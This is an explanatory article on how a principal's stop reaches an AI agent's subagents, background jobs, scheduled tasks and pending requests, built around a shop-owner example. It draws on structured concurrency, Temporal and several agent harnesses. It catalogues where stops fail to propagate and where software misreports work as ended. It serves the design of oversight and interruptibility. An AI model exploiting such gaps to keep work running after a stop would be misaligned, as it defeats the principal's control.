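# How a stop reaches an AI agent's subagents, background jobs and tool calls in progress

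## What a stop has to reach when an agent has delegated work

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and send requests to other companies' systems, one step after another, until a task is done. It can also delegate work by starting other agents, launching a program that runs for an hour, or scheduling a job for the middle of the night. A person who says "stop" normally wants all of this work to end, but the instruction arrives only in the conversation with the first agent. Passing a stop on to the rest of the work is an old problem in operating systems and networked software, and developers of agents now face it too.

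The *principal* is the person or organisation whose instructions the agent acts on. A *stop* is the principal's instruction to cease work, while a *revision* changes the work without ending it ("leave out anyone with a balance"). A *cancellation* is the message or mechanism that carries a stop to one piece of running work, so the software may need a dozen cancellations to carry out one stop. Lawmakers have so far mainly asked for a stop button. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) notes that the EU AI Act requires a button or similar procedure for high-risk systems. Perez argues that with agents, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, because control is divided among many actors.

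### The kinds of delegated work

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) defines an agent by its loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. The program that runs this loop around the model is the *harness*. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request to run a command or contact a service (a *tool call*), the harness carries it out and includes the result in its next request to the model. Halting an agent therefore means that its harness sends the model no more requests and starts no more tools. A command that the harness has already started usually runs as a separate program, so it can continue after the loop stops.

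A *subagent* is a second loop of the same kind that another agent, its *parent*, starts to do part of the task. An agent's subagents, their subagents and so on are its *descendants*, and together with the agent they form an *agent tree*. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, subagents run in the background by default and the tree can reach three layers below the main conversation, all within one session. A subagent can also run in its own process. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a system that splits a job into subtasks for agents operating a computer, cancelling a subtask kills its process.

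A *background job* is a process or task that keeps running while the agent that started it does something else. For example, Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* immediately returns an identifier and leaves the command running. According to Anthropic, when a command in Claude Code exceeds its time limit, the harness normally moves it to the background automatically instead of ending it.

A *scheduled task* is an entry in a scheduler until its time comes, and the scheduler may be part of the harness, the operating system or an external service. An *in-flight request* is one that the harness has sent to another system but has not yet received the outcome of. Any work on it happens on a computer that the principal may be unable to control.

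### A shop owner says "stop"

At four in the afternoon the owner of an online shop asks an assistant to close inactive customer accounts. A few minutes later, this is under way:

- Subagent A has picked out the inactive accounts and started its own subagent, A1, to close them. A1 closes one account every 2 seconds, in steps of 40 seconds. Each step is a single tool call that closes 20 accounts.
- Subagent B is writing a report on the clean-up.
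- A background script, a separate process on the same machine, is exporting customer records to a file.
- A scheduled check will run at 02:00 and close any accounts that have become inactive by then.
- A request to refund $40 to one customer has just gone to a payment company, which has not replied.

The owner types "stop" 10 seconds into one of A1's steps, with 5 of its 20 accounts closed. Suppose the harness halts the assistant and does nothing else. The assistant stops replying, so the stop appears to have worked. But A1 has its own loop, so it closes the other 15 accounts and goes on to the next 20. A keeps waiting for A1's results, and B keeps writing about a clean-up that the owner believes is over. The export script keeps running because it doesn't depend on the assistant's loop. The stop doesn't reach the scheduler, which will start the check at 02:00, and the payment company already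 has the refund request.

Current products separate these parts in much the same way. According to Anthropic, one key combination in Claude Code cancels the current reply, and another, pressed twice within three seconds, kills all background subagents in the session. Anthropic also documents a command that lists whatever is running in the background, so that the user can stop items one at a time. The harness in *Agentao* (2026) likewise lets a user cancel a turn (one round of the agent's work), a tool call or a background subagent.

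Cancelling every tool call already issued would not be enough either. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) planted faulty outputs in multi-agent workflows and counted the harmful actions that were still preventable when an alarm sounded. The agents had issued only 1 of these 76 actions, and the rest were going to come from steps that had not yet run. The study looked at spreading faults rather than stops, but the shop's accounts are also at risk from steps that have not yet run. The current step puts 15 accounts at risk, and A1's loop puts all the others on the list at risk.

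Cancelling a plan doesn't undo what came before it. In OpenClaw, an open-source harness, stopping a saved automation doesn't stop ordinary processes that the agent created while preparing it. *Background exec and process tool*, the OpenClaw page that documents this, tells users to stop those processes as well.

### Orphans

The owner could instead close the assistant's program. If A, A1 and B run inside that program, they end with it. The export script may well keep running, which would make it an *orphan*, meaning work that is still running after the agent or program that started it has ended. When only the assistant had halted, the stop had not reached A1, but A1 was not an orphan because its parent, A, had not ended. If A alone had ended, A1 would have become an orphan.

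Whether closing a program leaves orphans depends on its design. Docker's tool terminates all running jobs when the agent's session ends, and Claude Code clears up its background tasks when it exits. But a session dispatched from Claude Code's "agent view" screen keeps running by design after the user closes the screen. This is a *detached task*, one that somebody has deliberately allowed to outlive the agent or connection that started it. OpenClaw's Stop button cancels a request's ordinary commands but not anything that the agent started as an independent service. OpenClaw can also leave orphans by accident. On macOS, it loses track of any process that leaves its command's process group (the set of processes that the operating system can signal together), and that process keeps running even after the harness's central program has stopped.

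### Four possible results

For any piece of work, a stop can have one of four results. The work *never started*, it *stopped midway*, it *finished anyway*, or its *outcome is unknown*. In the shop they look like this:

| Part | Never started | Stopped midway | Finished anyway | Outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent A | Gives A1 no further accounts | Ends before collecting A1's results | Reports the clean-up as complete | Ends without leaving a result |
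| A1's current step | Too late for this | Between 5 and 19 accounts closed | All 20 closed | Database connection drops before the count comes back |
| A1's later steps | No more accounts close | A later step ends partway | Every account on the list closed | A1 ends without a record of its last step |
| Subagent B | Too late for this | Half a report | Whole report, perhaps describing work that never happened | No way to tell whether the last draft was saved |
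| Export script | Too late for this | File with some of the records | Complete file | A file exists, and nothing shows whether it is whole |
| 02:00 check | Entry deleted in time | Caught while running | New accounts closed overnight | Scheduler cannot be reached |
| $40 refund | Request lost on the way | Accepted, then withdrawn before payment | Customer has the money | No reply yet |

Whether work has stopped partway depends on the unit being considered. A1's assignment may stop partway even though each account is clearly open or closed. "Outcome unknown" differs from the other states because it describes a gap in someone's knowledge. The refund has either gone through or not, whatever response the harness has received. What the owner can do about it depends on the payment company.

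*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues design decisions drawn from building one desktop harness and manually testing ten others. It argues that the model should later receive different texts for a call that did not run and one that did not finish. A call that never started should read "not run". A call cut off by a crash should carry a warning that its outcome is unknown and needs checking before anyone repeats it. Joshi's own harness only partly does this, because after a crash it also marks calls that never started as unknown. That mistake is less harmful because it leads to a needless check, whereas treating a refund of unknown outcome as "not run" could pay the customer twice.

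### Sent, received and ended

Three events lie between the owner calling a stop and an account staying open. The stop is *sent* when the owner gives it and the harness dispatches a cancellation. It is *received* when the program running the work gets that cancellation. The work has *ended* when nothing more will happen because of it. These events are separate for each part of the shop and may be far apart in time. B may have ended before A1 receives a cancellation, and the payment company may never receive one. The length of the gaps depends mostly on how often the running work checks for a cancellation and whether anything can force it to end.

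Software often reports one of these events as another. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, in a mode of the harness that runs a single task and exits. The harness immediately recorded the result as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its side effect (its lasting change to something outside the harness). The program exited after about 30 seconds with the code that signals success. This happened in all three attempts. Three runs on one builder's own program are little evidence of how common the fault is, but they show how it looks to a user, who is told that the work has ended when the harness has only stopped waiting for it. Killing the whole harness did end the command in all three of Joshi's tests of that method, so on this evidence it was more reliable than Ctrl-C.

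OpenClaw distinguishes a request to cancel a process from confirmation that the process has ended. When an agent kills an active process, a successful response sets `cancellationRequested` to true and `terminationConfirmed` to false, and the agent then has to poll until the final result arrives. In *Agentao*, the harness passes *cancellation tokens*, shared objects that running work checks to see whether it has been cancelled, to the tools that support them. It also logs a closing event for every call, so that every start in the log has an outcome. If a tool doesn't support tokens, the log could therefore mark its call "cancelled" before the tool has actually stopped.

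Since the three events take time, an action can finish before a stop reaches it. Say the payment company pays the $40 and sends its confirmation just as the owner is typing. The owner sees "stopping" and then "refund paid", and could easily conclude that the assistant ignored the instruction, when the payment was made before the stop and only the confirmation arrived after it. A cancellation can also come too late. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* allows a cancellation only for a subtask that is still running, so one that has just finished can't be cancelled.

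A late approval can also let a step run after a stop. In one case Joshi lists, the approval request stays on the screen after the stop, and the user clicks "Allow" a moment late. Timestamps are unreliable for showing which came first, because two events can fall in the same millisecond, so Joshi advises testers to number the requests and order them by number.

### Where the approaches part

There are four main views on how a stop should reach delegated work. The first is that delegated work should end when the agent that started it ends, so halting the assistant also ends A, A1, B and the export script. The second is that delegated work should run until someone stops it by name, so the owner, or the assistant on the owner's behalf, has to pick out what else must end. The third is that a stop should remove permission to act, so A1's loop may keep running but the shop's database refuses its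 next attempt to close an account. The fourth is that the software should tell agents to stop and have them pass the message on, from the assistant to A and from A to A1, with each winding up its own work.

The disagreements are over what, if anything, may keep running after the agent that started it has ended, and whether to let running work finish or kill it. People also disagree about who handles a request that another company has already received, whether a revision requires cancelling everything first, how to prevent stopped work from restarting later, and what evidence is enough to tell the owner that nothing is still running.

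## The view that delegated work should end with the agent that started it

When only the assistant halts, A, A1 and B carry on because nothing in the software ties their lifetimes to the assistant's. *Structured concurrency* is a programming rule that ties them. A block of code that starts several tasks can't finish until all of them have ended, either by completing or by being cancelled. Martin Sústrik, creator of the messaging library ZeroMQ, coined the term, and Nathaniel J. Smith's *Notes on structured concurrency* (2018) popularised it. Smith was writing about ordinary programs, but a subagent is a task started by another task, so most of his argument applies to agent trees.

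### Smith's case against the "go" statement

In the Go programming language, `go f()` starts the function `f` and moves on to the next line without waiting for `f` to finish. Most languages have an equivalent, and Smith calls them all "go statements". He compares them to `goto`, an instruction in early languages that let a program jump to any other line. Edsger Dijkstra argued against `goto` in the late 1960s because it stopped programmers from treating a function as a black box. Normally a function returns control to its caller, so a programmer can call `print` without knowing how it works. If any function might jump somewhere else instead, the programmer has to read all of them.

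Smith argues that background tasks break the black box in the same way. A function may return while something it started is still running, and the caller can't tell without reading its code and the code of everything it calls. Many languages can close a file automatically at the end of a block, but a background task started inside the block may still be using the file. Errors normally travel from a function to its caller, but a background task has no caller to receive them. Smith complained that every mainstream system he knew dropped such errors, at best after printing a message.

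Trio, Smith's Python library, has no go statement. A task can start others only inside a block called a *nursery*:

```
open a nursery:
    start A in the nursery
    start B in the nursery
# the program gets here only after A and B have both ended
```

If the parent reaches the end of the block before its children finish, it waits for them. If A opens its own nursery for A1, A can't end before A1 does, and the assistant can't end before A. So once the assistant's outermost block has finished, its whole agent tree has ended. Sending out cancellations alone doesn't guarantee this.

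Smith's evidence that the rule produces better programs is mostly his own experience. He used Trio to write a known algorithm for opening network connections and got its logic right the first time. His version was less than a fifteenth as long as the best one for Twisted, an older Python library, which ran to almost 600 lines and had at least one bug. According to rednafi's *Structured concurrency & Go*, a programmer's comparison of Go with Python and Kotlin, Smith estimated that structured concurrency would not have prevented about a quarter of the 171 concurrency bugs in a study of Go projects such as Docker and Kubernetes. He thought it would have ruled out some of the hardest to understand, in which a library started background tasks that nobody expected.

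### From cancellation tokens to cancel scopes

Waiting alone wouldn't help the shop owner, because A1 would still close every account on the list. The rule also needs a way to cancel the work. Smith's *Timeouts and cancellation for humans* (2018) favours cancellation tokens over the older method of interrupting one task at a time, which can leave work started by that task running. A token covers all the code that receives it, from a single function to a large set of workers.

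The weakness of tokens is that programmers have to pass them on by hand in every call. Smith's 2018 examples came from large, well-funded projects. Some of C#'s networking functions accepted a token and did nothing with it. Go's function for opening a connection needed 40 lines of code and a background task to support tokens, and its first version had a timing bug that took a year to surface in production.

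Trio's answer is the *cancel scope*, a block whose token the library applies automatically to every operation that waits inside it. This includes the operations of tasks in nurseries opened there. Scopes can also nest, so a ten-second limit on one request can sit inside a scope that covers the whole session. Together, scopes and nurseries work like this:

```
cancel(scope):
    mark the scope, and every scope nested in it, as cancelled

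stop_check():                  # part of every operation that waits
    if the task's scope is marked and no shield protects it:
        raise Cancelled        # leave the block, running cleanup on the way

run(block):
    run the block's own code and the tasks it starts
    if any of them fails:
        save the error
        cancel(the block's scope)
    wait until every task has ended, cleanup included
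    pass any saved errors to the parent, or return normally
```

Suppose the owner's harness worked this way, with A and B in the assistant's nursery and A1 in A's. When it receives "stop", the harness cancels the scope around the assistant and so marks A, A1 and B as cancelled at once. The mark has no effect until a task reaches a *stop check*, a point where it can detect a cancellation and act on it. B is waiting for text from the model, and that wait includes a stop check, so B ends almost immediately. A is waiting for A1, and the cancellation interrupts that wait just as quickly, but A's nursery stays open until A1 has ended.

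A1 is in the middle of a tool call. If the tool checks for a stop between accounts, A1 ends within about 2 seconds, with 5 or 6 accounts closed. If the only stop checks come between tool calls, the call runs for its remaining 30 seconds and closes all 20 accounts. Then A ends, then the assistant, and only then should the harness display "stopped".

Trio checks for cancellation in operations that might otherwise wait forever, such as reading from a network connection. These operations can usually fail for other reasons, so the code around them tends to have error handling already. Programmers have to add checks to long calculations by hand. Checking everywhere would stop tasks sooner, but it would be dangerous because a cancellation could interrupt a task halfway through changing data. In a discussion of Go, Smith said that Java and Windows had both tried this and "both got burned, badly".

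Trio also uses cancellation to handle errors. When one task in a nursery fails, Trio cancels the others, waits for them to end and raises the error in the parent. This may be too strict for agents. If B crashed while writing its report, a plain nursery would also cancel A and A1 and leave the clean-up half done. Smith allows for nurseries with other policies, such as restarting the failed task. Kotlin's `supervisorScope` lets the remaining tasks carry on after one fails.

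### Cancellation that stays in force

Python's standard library for concurrent tasks, asyncio, treats a cancellation as a single event. Python's documentation says that cancelling a task raises an error in it "at the next opportunity", and recommends that tasks clean up in a `finally` block, which runs however the main code ends. After that error, the task's later operations behave as if nobody had cancelled it.

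Smith shows how this goes wrong in a program that sends messages over a connection. The other end drops off the network and the send hangs, so someone cancels it. The `finally` block then tries to use the same dead connection to send the closing message that the protocol calls for. That send also hangs, and nothing cancels it. If the parent must wait for cleanup, one dead connection can keep a whole agent tree from finishing.

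In Trio, by contrast, a cancellation stays in effect. Every later stop check in the cancelled scope raises the error again, so the closing message fails at once and the task ends. Chris Jerdonek objected in a 2018 Python mailing list thread, *Blog post: Timeouts and cancellation for humans*, that this leaves no time for cleanup. He pointed out that an asyncio program can cancel a task and then wait for it with a separate, shorter time limit.

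A1 shows why this matters. As it ends, it should record which accounts it has closed, but writing to a log over the network involves waiting, so in a cancelled Trio scope the write would fail. Trio's remedy is to *shield* a scope, which keeps outside cancellations from reaching the code in it. The shielded scope can have its own deadline:

```
try:
    close the accounts one at a time
finally:
    open a scope (shielded, 5-second deadline):
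        write the list of closed accounts to the log
```

Without the deadline, a shielded task can hang forever, as in asyncio. Smith saw shielding as a tool for rare cases and told ordinary Trio users who felt they needed it to rethink their design. In his reply to Jerdonek, he suggested a gentler mechanism, a "soft cancelled" state in which the main work would stop immediately but designated cleanup code could run until a grace period expired. He said he hadn't fully worked the idea out. For agents that change customers' data, the case for protected cleanup looks stronger than Smith allowed. Without it, A1 may leave no record of what it did, and the owner would have to compare the database with an old copy to find out.

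### Go, Kotlin, Python and Java

Go supports both halves of the rule, cancelling and waiting, but with separate tools. A Go *context* is a cancellation token that functions conventionally take as their first argument. Cancelling it changes its state for every function that holds it, but the code that cancels it doesn't wait for those functions to finish. As rednafi explains, programmers wait for tasks with `WaitGroup` or with `errgroup`, which also cancels the remaining tasks when one fails. A programmer who uses a context without a group can request a stop but can't tell when the work has ended. Each task must also check the context itself, and a loop that never does so runs until the program exits.

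In Python and Kotlin, most library operations that wait also check for cancellation, so ordinary code checks often. In both languages, cancellation still doesn't stop a loop that only calculates.

Closing Java's `StructuredTaskScope` interrupts any tasks still running in it and waits for them to finish. Bateman, Klang and Pressler (2025) warn in *JEP 525*, one of the feature's official design documents, that a task that doesn't respond to interrupts may delay the closing indefinitely. The other languages have the same problem wherever a block waits for its tasks. Structured concurrency guarantees that nothing is still running when the block ends, but it can't guarantee that the block ends soon. An unresponsive task therefore leaves the program stuck instead of becoming an orphan. A stuck program is usually easier to notice, though someone may still have to kill the task from outside.

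| Language | What waits for the tasks | How cancellation takes effect | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | `errgroup` or `WaitGroup`, if the programmer uses one | Each task tests the context | No support in the language itself; Go 1.26 adds an experimental tool for finding tasks that are stuck for good |
| Kotlin | `coroutineScope` | Error at the next operation that can pause | Part of its standard concurrency library since version 0.26 |
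| Python | `TaskGroup` | One error, at the next opportunity | Standard since Python 3.11; 3.15 adds a method for ending a group early |
| Java | `StructuredTaskScope` | Thread interrupt | Preview in JDK 26 and 27; final in JDK 28, due in March 2027 |

Java took two experimental rounds and seven previews to finalize structured concurrency. InfoQ's *JEP 533 Tightens Exception Handling in Java's Structured Concurrency for JDK 27* (2026) reports that the seventh preview changed how errors leave a scope but kept the structural guarantees. Owen's *What final structured concurrency in JDK 28 means* (2026) says the final version is identical to that preview.

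The Go developers turned down *Go 2: use structured concurrency*, a proposal on the language's issue tracker to make a program wait for a task whenever the variable holding it went out of use. Ian Lance Taylor of the Go team replied that this would break essentially all existing Go code. He also thought that changing the language for one technique was premature without a wider discussion.

Another participant in that discussion disliked automatic cancellation. When a function takes a context as an argument, this participant said, the caller can see that it supports cancellation, but with automatic propagation the caller has to search the documentation or source code. This is a fair point for agent tools, which many different people write, but Smith's C# example weakens it, since those functions took a token and ignored it.

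### One abort signal for the whole tree

Some agent frameworks apply the same idea to language-model agents. Sema Code, an engine for coding agents from the appliance maker Midea, keeps a single *abort controller* (an object that sends a cancellation signal) for each session. In *Sema Code*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that each subagent has its own conversation history and task list and shares only the abort controller with the main agent. One signal from the user can therefore reach every subagent without anyone having to find them first. Subagents can't start further subagents, so A1 would have to be a direct child of the assistant.

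The engine handles an interrupt at four points. If it comes after the model has requested some tools but before any has run, the engine fills in a "cancelled" placeholder for each, because gaps in the record would cause errors in later requests to the model. If it comes just before a particular tool starts, the engine skips that tool. While a tool is running, the engine keeps a user's refusal to approve an action in the history, but treats an abort differently. After the tools have finished, it ends the loop before the next request to the model. Three of these checks happen between tool calls, so whether A1 could stop at 5 or 6 accounts would depend on how the account-closing tool responds to the signal. Wang and colleagues tested the engine by deploying it in two products and didn't measure interrupts separately, so their claim that the signal reliably ends all subagents is based on the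 engine's design.

According to the *Cancellation* page for VoltAgent, a JavaScript framework, subagents also inherit their parent's signal, and cancelling the supervising agent cancels all tool executions within them. But a tool's author still has to write code that uses the signal. The page's sample tool, for example, checks the signal and then passes it to a web request.

The page also suggests registering cleanup code to run when the signal fires. JavaScript doesn't wait for asynchronous cleanup, so the agent's call may return before it finishes. Like Go's context, an abort signal carries the stop to the whole tree, but a developer who also wants the parent to exit last has to write that part separately.

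When L3M, a research system from Amazon, retires an agent, it also retires every agent below it, deepest first (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026, *L3M*). *Retiring* an agent deletes its working directory and the record of what it may do, so nothing can run under that name again. L3M keeps the agent's log and finished work. It represents each agent as a name and a set of records in a shared Git repository, the kind of store that programmers use to track versions of code. The names nest, so a worker that `alice/main` starts might be `alice/main/worker`, and the list of names also shows the agent tree.

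L3M also turns Smith's rule into a permission. An agent's right to start others has three levels: `off`, `drive` and `persist`. At the `drive` level, it may start only children that L3M retires as soon as the call that started them returns. A child's permissions at its start can't exceed its parent's, so if an assistant had `drive`, neither A nor any agent below A could start with the right to create long-lived agents. Eisenach and colleagues prove the check mathematically, but the proof covers the plan that L3M makes when a child starts, not how quickly a command that is already running would end.

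### Work that should outlive its parent

People often want work to continue after whatever started it has finished. The shop owner might want the customer export whether or not the clean-up goes ahead. Tying work to a connection is even riskier. When a VoltAgent client connects to the agent over the web, closing the connection aborts the agent, so a dropped Wi-Fi signal could end a clean-up that nobody wanted to stop.

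Smith's reply is to start such work in a nursery that stays open longer. The harness could open one nursery for the whole session and pass it to A, which could start the export there. The export could then outlast A, but not the session. Anyone reading the code that calls A would see this exception, because the call passes in the outside nursery. If that nursery has already closed, Trio raises an error instead of starting the task. The `persist` level in L3M is a similar exception, which someone has to grant.

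This works well when the person writing the code knows in advance how long each task should last. The owner may not know until they type "stop", and by then the export is already in one nursery or the other. Harnesses also move work outwards while it is running. When a command in Sema Code exceeds its time limit, the engine detaches it and hands it to a separate background manager, much as Claude Code does. The command is then no longer part of the assistant's work, but nothing in the calling code shows the change. Smith's argument depends on such changes being visible in the code. Once work has left the scope, someone has to know that it exists in order to stop it, and the case for stopping work by name starts from this problem.

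### The edge of the program

A cancel scope affects only code that runs inside its program and uses its stop checks. In *Discussion: "Timeouts and cancellation for humans"*, on Trio's forum, a reader describes putting an ordinary web request inside a Trio time limit, which had no effect. The library that made the request ran in the same program but didn't use Trio's operations, so it never reached a stop check. Smith's essay had imagined a version of that library adapted to Trio.

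Agents depend heavily on work that runs outside the harness. A scope can end the shop's export script only if a task inside the scope waits for the script and terminates it on cancellation. Without such a task, the script keeps running after the scope is cancelled. If the harness crashes, its scopes disappear from memory and the script may become an orphan.

The 02:00 check is harder to bring into a scope because there is no running task to cancel before then. The harness could start a task that sleeps until 02:00, which is how Trio handles delayed work, and the owner's stop would then cancel it. But closing the assistant's program in the evening would cancel it too, and people usually use a scheduler so that a job still runs after the program closes. Cancelling the refund call ends the harness's wait for a reply, but the payment company still has the request.

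L3M keeps the agent tree on disk, so a background program on each machine can retire agents whose lifetime is over even if the session that started them is no longer running. Eisenach and colleagues say that L3M can restore files from its own journal but can't take back a web request that has already left the machine.

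## The view that delegated work should run until someone stops it by name

Several current agent systems treat it as normal for a delegated task to run with no parent agent waiting for it. The task runs until it finishes, it reaches a limit, or someone stops that task specifically. It keeps running even if the agent that started it has ended.

### The case for letting work outlive its parent

Some jobs run longer than a person's connection is likely to last. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source harness that kept an agent working for 85.5 hours on ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. Over three and a half days, a person will close a laptop, lose a network connection or restart a terminal. If any of these ended the work, it would probably never finish, even though nobody had asked for it to stop. The run doesn't show that detaching such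 jobs gives better results, and on this task the choice of harness made little difference to the final records.

Agents also have a reason to end their turns early. When an OpenClaw agent starts a subagent, it gets a receipt without waiting for the task to finish, and the result comes back later as a message. The assistant could hand the clean-up to A, tell the owner that it has started, and end its turn. If A had to end with that turn, the assistant could delegate only work it was prepared to wait for. This is a good argument against tying work to a single turn, but work could still be tied to the whole session, as it is in Smith's outer nursery.

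Finally, people may want to stop one line of work and keep another, such as the customer export. Stopping A by name would also stop A1, while B and the export carried on. But B would then be writing a report on a clean-up that had ended halfway, so whoever chooses what to stop has to know which pieces of work depend on each other.

### Records, handles and a rule for the parent's end

A detached task needs a *handle*, an identifier that lets other programs find and act on it. Docker's *Background Agents Tool* returns one whenever an agent starts a subagent in the background. The agent can then list its tasks, read a task's output, wait for a group of tasks or stop a single task by its handle.

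Docker stops these tasks when its runtime shuts down, so the list only has to last as long as the program. Work that should survive a restart needs a record on disk of what is running, who started it and who may stop it. In Prime Agent, a *daemon* (a program that runs permanently in the background) owns every session. Each session has a stable identifier and a stable link to its parent, so the agent tree keeps its shape when the daemon unloads and later reloads a session.

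According to OpenClaw's *Background tasks*, OpenClaw used to keep one ledger for most of its detached work, including each subagent and each run of a scheduled job. An entry went from "queued" to "running" and then to a final status such as "succeeded", "cancelled" or "lost". "Lost" meant that OpenClaw could no longer find the state behind the task after a five-minute grace period. A user could cancel a task by its identifier. OpenClaw didn't report a new success for a run whose end it couldn't confirm.

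A handle must also keep pointing at the same work. A session's name can outlast the session, and a new session may later use it. OpenClaw therefore records the original session's identity as well as its name. If the name no longer refers to that session, a stop command finds the record but kills nothing and reports the reason. This protects the new session from a stop meant for the old one. Any old work that remains then needs a separate check.

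The record also needs a rule for what happens to a task when its parent ends.

### Temporal's parent close policy

Temporal is a platform for long-running programs, which it calls workflows, and it saves their progress so that they can survive crashes. A workflow can start child workflows, and a developer can choose a rule for each child. Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* offers three:

- **Terminate**, the default, ends the child by force.
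- **Request cancel** sends the child a cancellation request, so it can clean up before it ends.
- **Abandon** leaves the child running.

Suppose a developer built the shop's assistant, its subagents and the export as workflows. A sensible set of choices might be:

| Work | Parent | Policy | What happens when the parent closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent A | Assistant | Request cancel | A gets a request and can record what it has done |
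| A1 | A | Request cancel | A1 gets a request once A has closed |
| Subagent B | Assistant | Terminate | B ends at once, perhaps with half a report |
| Export | Assistant | Abandon | The export runs until it finishes or somebody stops it |

Nothing in the table covers the 02:00 check or the refund, because the policy affects only child workflows.

If the stop reached A1 only through the policy, it would not arrive until A had finished its own cleanup. If that took 30 seconds, A1 would close another 15 accounts. Temporal has a separate mechanism that avoids this delay. Much as in Trio, cancelling a scope in the parent's code automatically cancels any child workflow inside it while the parent is still running.

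The policy has another weakness for agents. It applies regardless of why the parent ended, as a reply in the forum thread *Parent and child workflow close policy* explains. The rule that cancels A after a crash also cancels A when the assistant finishes its turn. Under the default, the export would also be killed when the assistant finishes normally.

Amazon's Simple Workflow Service, an older system of the same kind, has the same three choices, but AWS says its policy takes effect when someone terminates the parent or the parent exceeds its time limit. That is closer to what the shop needs, because the owner probably wants A to keep running after the assistant's turn ends and to end when the owner says "stop". A Temporal developer could get a similar result by setting A to "abandon" and cancelling its scope when a stop arrives.

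### Which OpenClaw commands reach the children

OpenClaw's rules distinguish a user's explicit instruction to stop from other events that end or pause a parent agent's work. According to its *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, a subagent stays independent when its parent finishes, times out or *yields* (ends its turn to wait for results). Most forms of explicit stop do reach the subagents. The document's table of stops includes requests such as `chat.abort`, which other programs send to the Gateway, OpenClaw's central program.

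| Command or event | Effect on the children | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| `/stop` in the chat that started the work | Cancels the active tree of subagents | Ends the session's current work and clears its queue |
| `chat.abort` with the identifier of a run | Cancels that run's children and their descendants | Leaves unrelated turns and session-wide queues alone |
| `sessions.abort` for a whole session | Requests cancellation of all descendants | Clears queued messages only if the caller asks for that |
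| `chat.abort` without an identifier | None | Ends the parent's work only |
| Cancelling one queued message | None | Leaves the active run and other queued messages alone |
| Resetting the whole conversation | Cancels unfinished subagents | Also ends independent background services |
| Parent finishes, yields or times out | None | Ordinary commands may keep running after a normal finish |

The two forms of `chat.abort` differ only in whether the caller supplies a run identifier, and only the form with the identifier reaches the children. A stop button wired to the form without it would cause the failure at the start of the shop example, in which the assistant goes quiet while A, A1 and B keep running.

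A stop on a parent run also ends ordinary commands that its subagents started, even if the subagent has already finished. This would include A1's account-closing command if A1 ran it as an ordinary command. Independent services, which an agent starts with `background: true`, keep running after the stop, and the user has to end each one through its own handle. OpenClaw also ends them when the user resets or deletes the session, because nothing would manage them afterwards.

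A full reset is also stricter than a stop, because OpenClaw reports a failure before clearing the conversation if it can't cancel every subagent. The user therefore still has the context needed to find the ones that remain.

OpenClaw didn't always have these rules. When the project was called Clawdbot, the documented `/stop` command ended the current run and cleared the queue. A change titled *fix: /stop aborts subagents*, found in a mirror of the code from that time, made the command also look up unfinished subagents that the current session had started, try to abort each one and reply with a count, such as "Stopped 2 sub-agents."

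That first version counted a subagent as stopped if the abort succeeded or if there was queued work to clear. It left out any subagent whose abort failed and whose queue was empty, so the owner might have read "Stopped 1" without learning that another subagent was still running. It also searched only one level down, so it would have looked for A and B but not for A1. The current version reports the number of failures as well as successes and treats an incomplete cancellation as an error.

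The commit shows that a developer can add independent subagents first and a stop that reaches them later, which is harder to do under structured concurrency. One commit can't show how often harnesses have had this gap.

### Sessions that outlive the screen

Claude Code's background sessions can keep running after their screen is closed because a supervisor process runs each one as a separate program. Anthropic says that sessions also survive when the machine sleeps, and that their processes resume when it wakes. If the owner closed the laptop at four and opened it the next morning, A1 could resume closing accounts. Shutting the machine down does stop running sessions.

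Leaving a background session never stops it. The left arrow key, Ctrl+Z, `/exit` and pressing Ctrl+C twice on an empty prompt all detach the user while the work continues. To end the session from inside, the user types `/stop`. Closing the terminal also leaves a background session running, but it ends an ordinary session started in that terminal. The `/status` command shows which kind of session the user is in.

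Stopping a session's process may not end all of its work either. By default, background commands and subagents that Claude started in the session carry over to the session's next process. Deleting the session ends them, and a setting makes them end with the process instead. An owner who wants to be sure the export ends would do better to delete the session than just stop it.

Claude Code's agent view lists sessions but doesn't give subagents their own rows. The owner would see one row for the assistant and have to open that session to look for A, A1 and B. Prime Agent shows the whole tree, and its user can open any subagent's session, read its history, give it new instructions and leave without interrupting it. The owner could therefore find A1 directly, but would still have to realise that A1 was the one closing accounts.

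### Time ceilings as a backstop

Someone may forget a detached task or lose its handle, so some systems also limit how long one can run. Cloudflare's *Agents SDK adds background sub-agents and a unified turn entry point* describes detached subagent runs, which return a handle at once and continue after the turn that started them ends. A run's record survives software updates and the agent's removal from memory. The agent can cancel a run by calling `cancelAgentTool` with its identifier, and by default a run can't last more than 24 hours.

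Cloudflare says the ceiling is meant to keep abandoned runs from occupying one of a limited number of places forever. The ceiling does little to protect the shop's customers, because at one account every 2 seconds, A1 could close 43,200 accounts in 24 hours. But the same ceiling would have cut the 85.5-hour Prime Agent run short on its first day. A useful limit has to be based on the job. If A1's list held 600 accounts, the work should take about 20 minutes, and a half-hour limit would leave some slack.

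A harness can limit more than time. In Prime Agent's autonomous mode, where the agent continues from turn to turn without further prompting, the user can also cap the number of turns and the amount of text the model processes. A1 uses one turn for every 20 accounts, so a cap of 10 turns would limit it to 200 accounts however fast it worked.

A time limit on waiting for subagents doesn't stop them. Docker's command for collecting results waits 300 seconds by default, but the subagents keep running if that time runs out or someone cancels the wait. According to an older version of its documentation, OpenClaw also let subagents run with no time limit unless the user or the agent set one.

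### What a stop by name depends on

A named stop can reach only work that is on some list, and those lists are incomplete. In Cloudflare's *Sub-agents*, forcibly stopping a subagent also stops all the subagents below it. But each subagent's schedules belong to that subagent, so if A1 had created the 02:00 check, A couldn't find or cancel it with A's own scheduling functions. A parent also can't list or control the workflows its subagents start unless a developer writes functions for this in the subagent and calls them from the parent.

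A complete list wouldn't be enough if the harness couldn't stop everything on it. OpenClaw's old ledger included subagents that belonged to other harnesses, such as OpenAI's Codex, but it wouldn't cancel them. The user had to cancel them through the harness that ran them.

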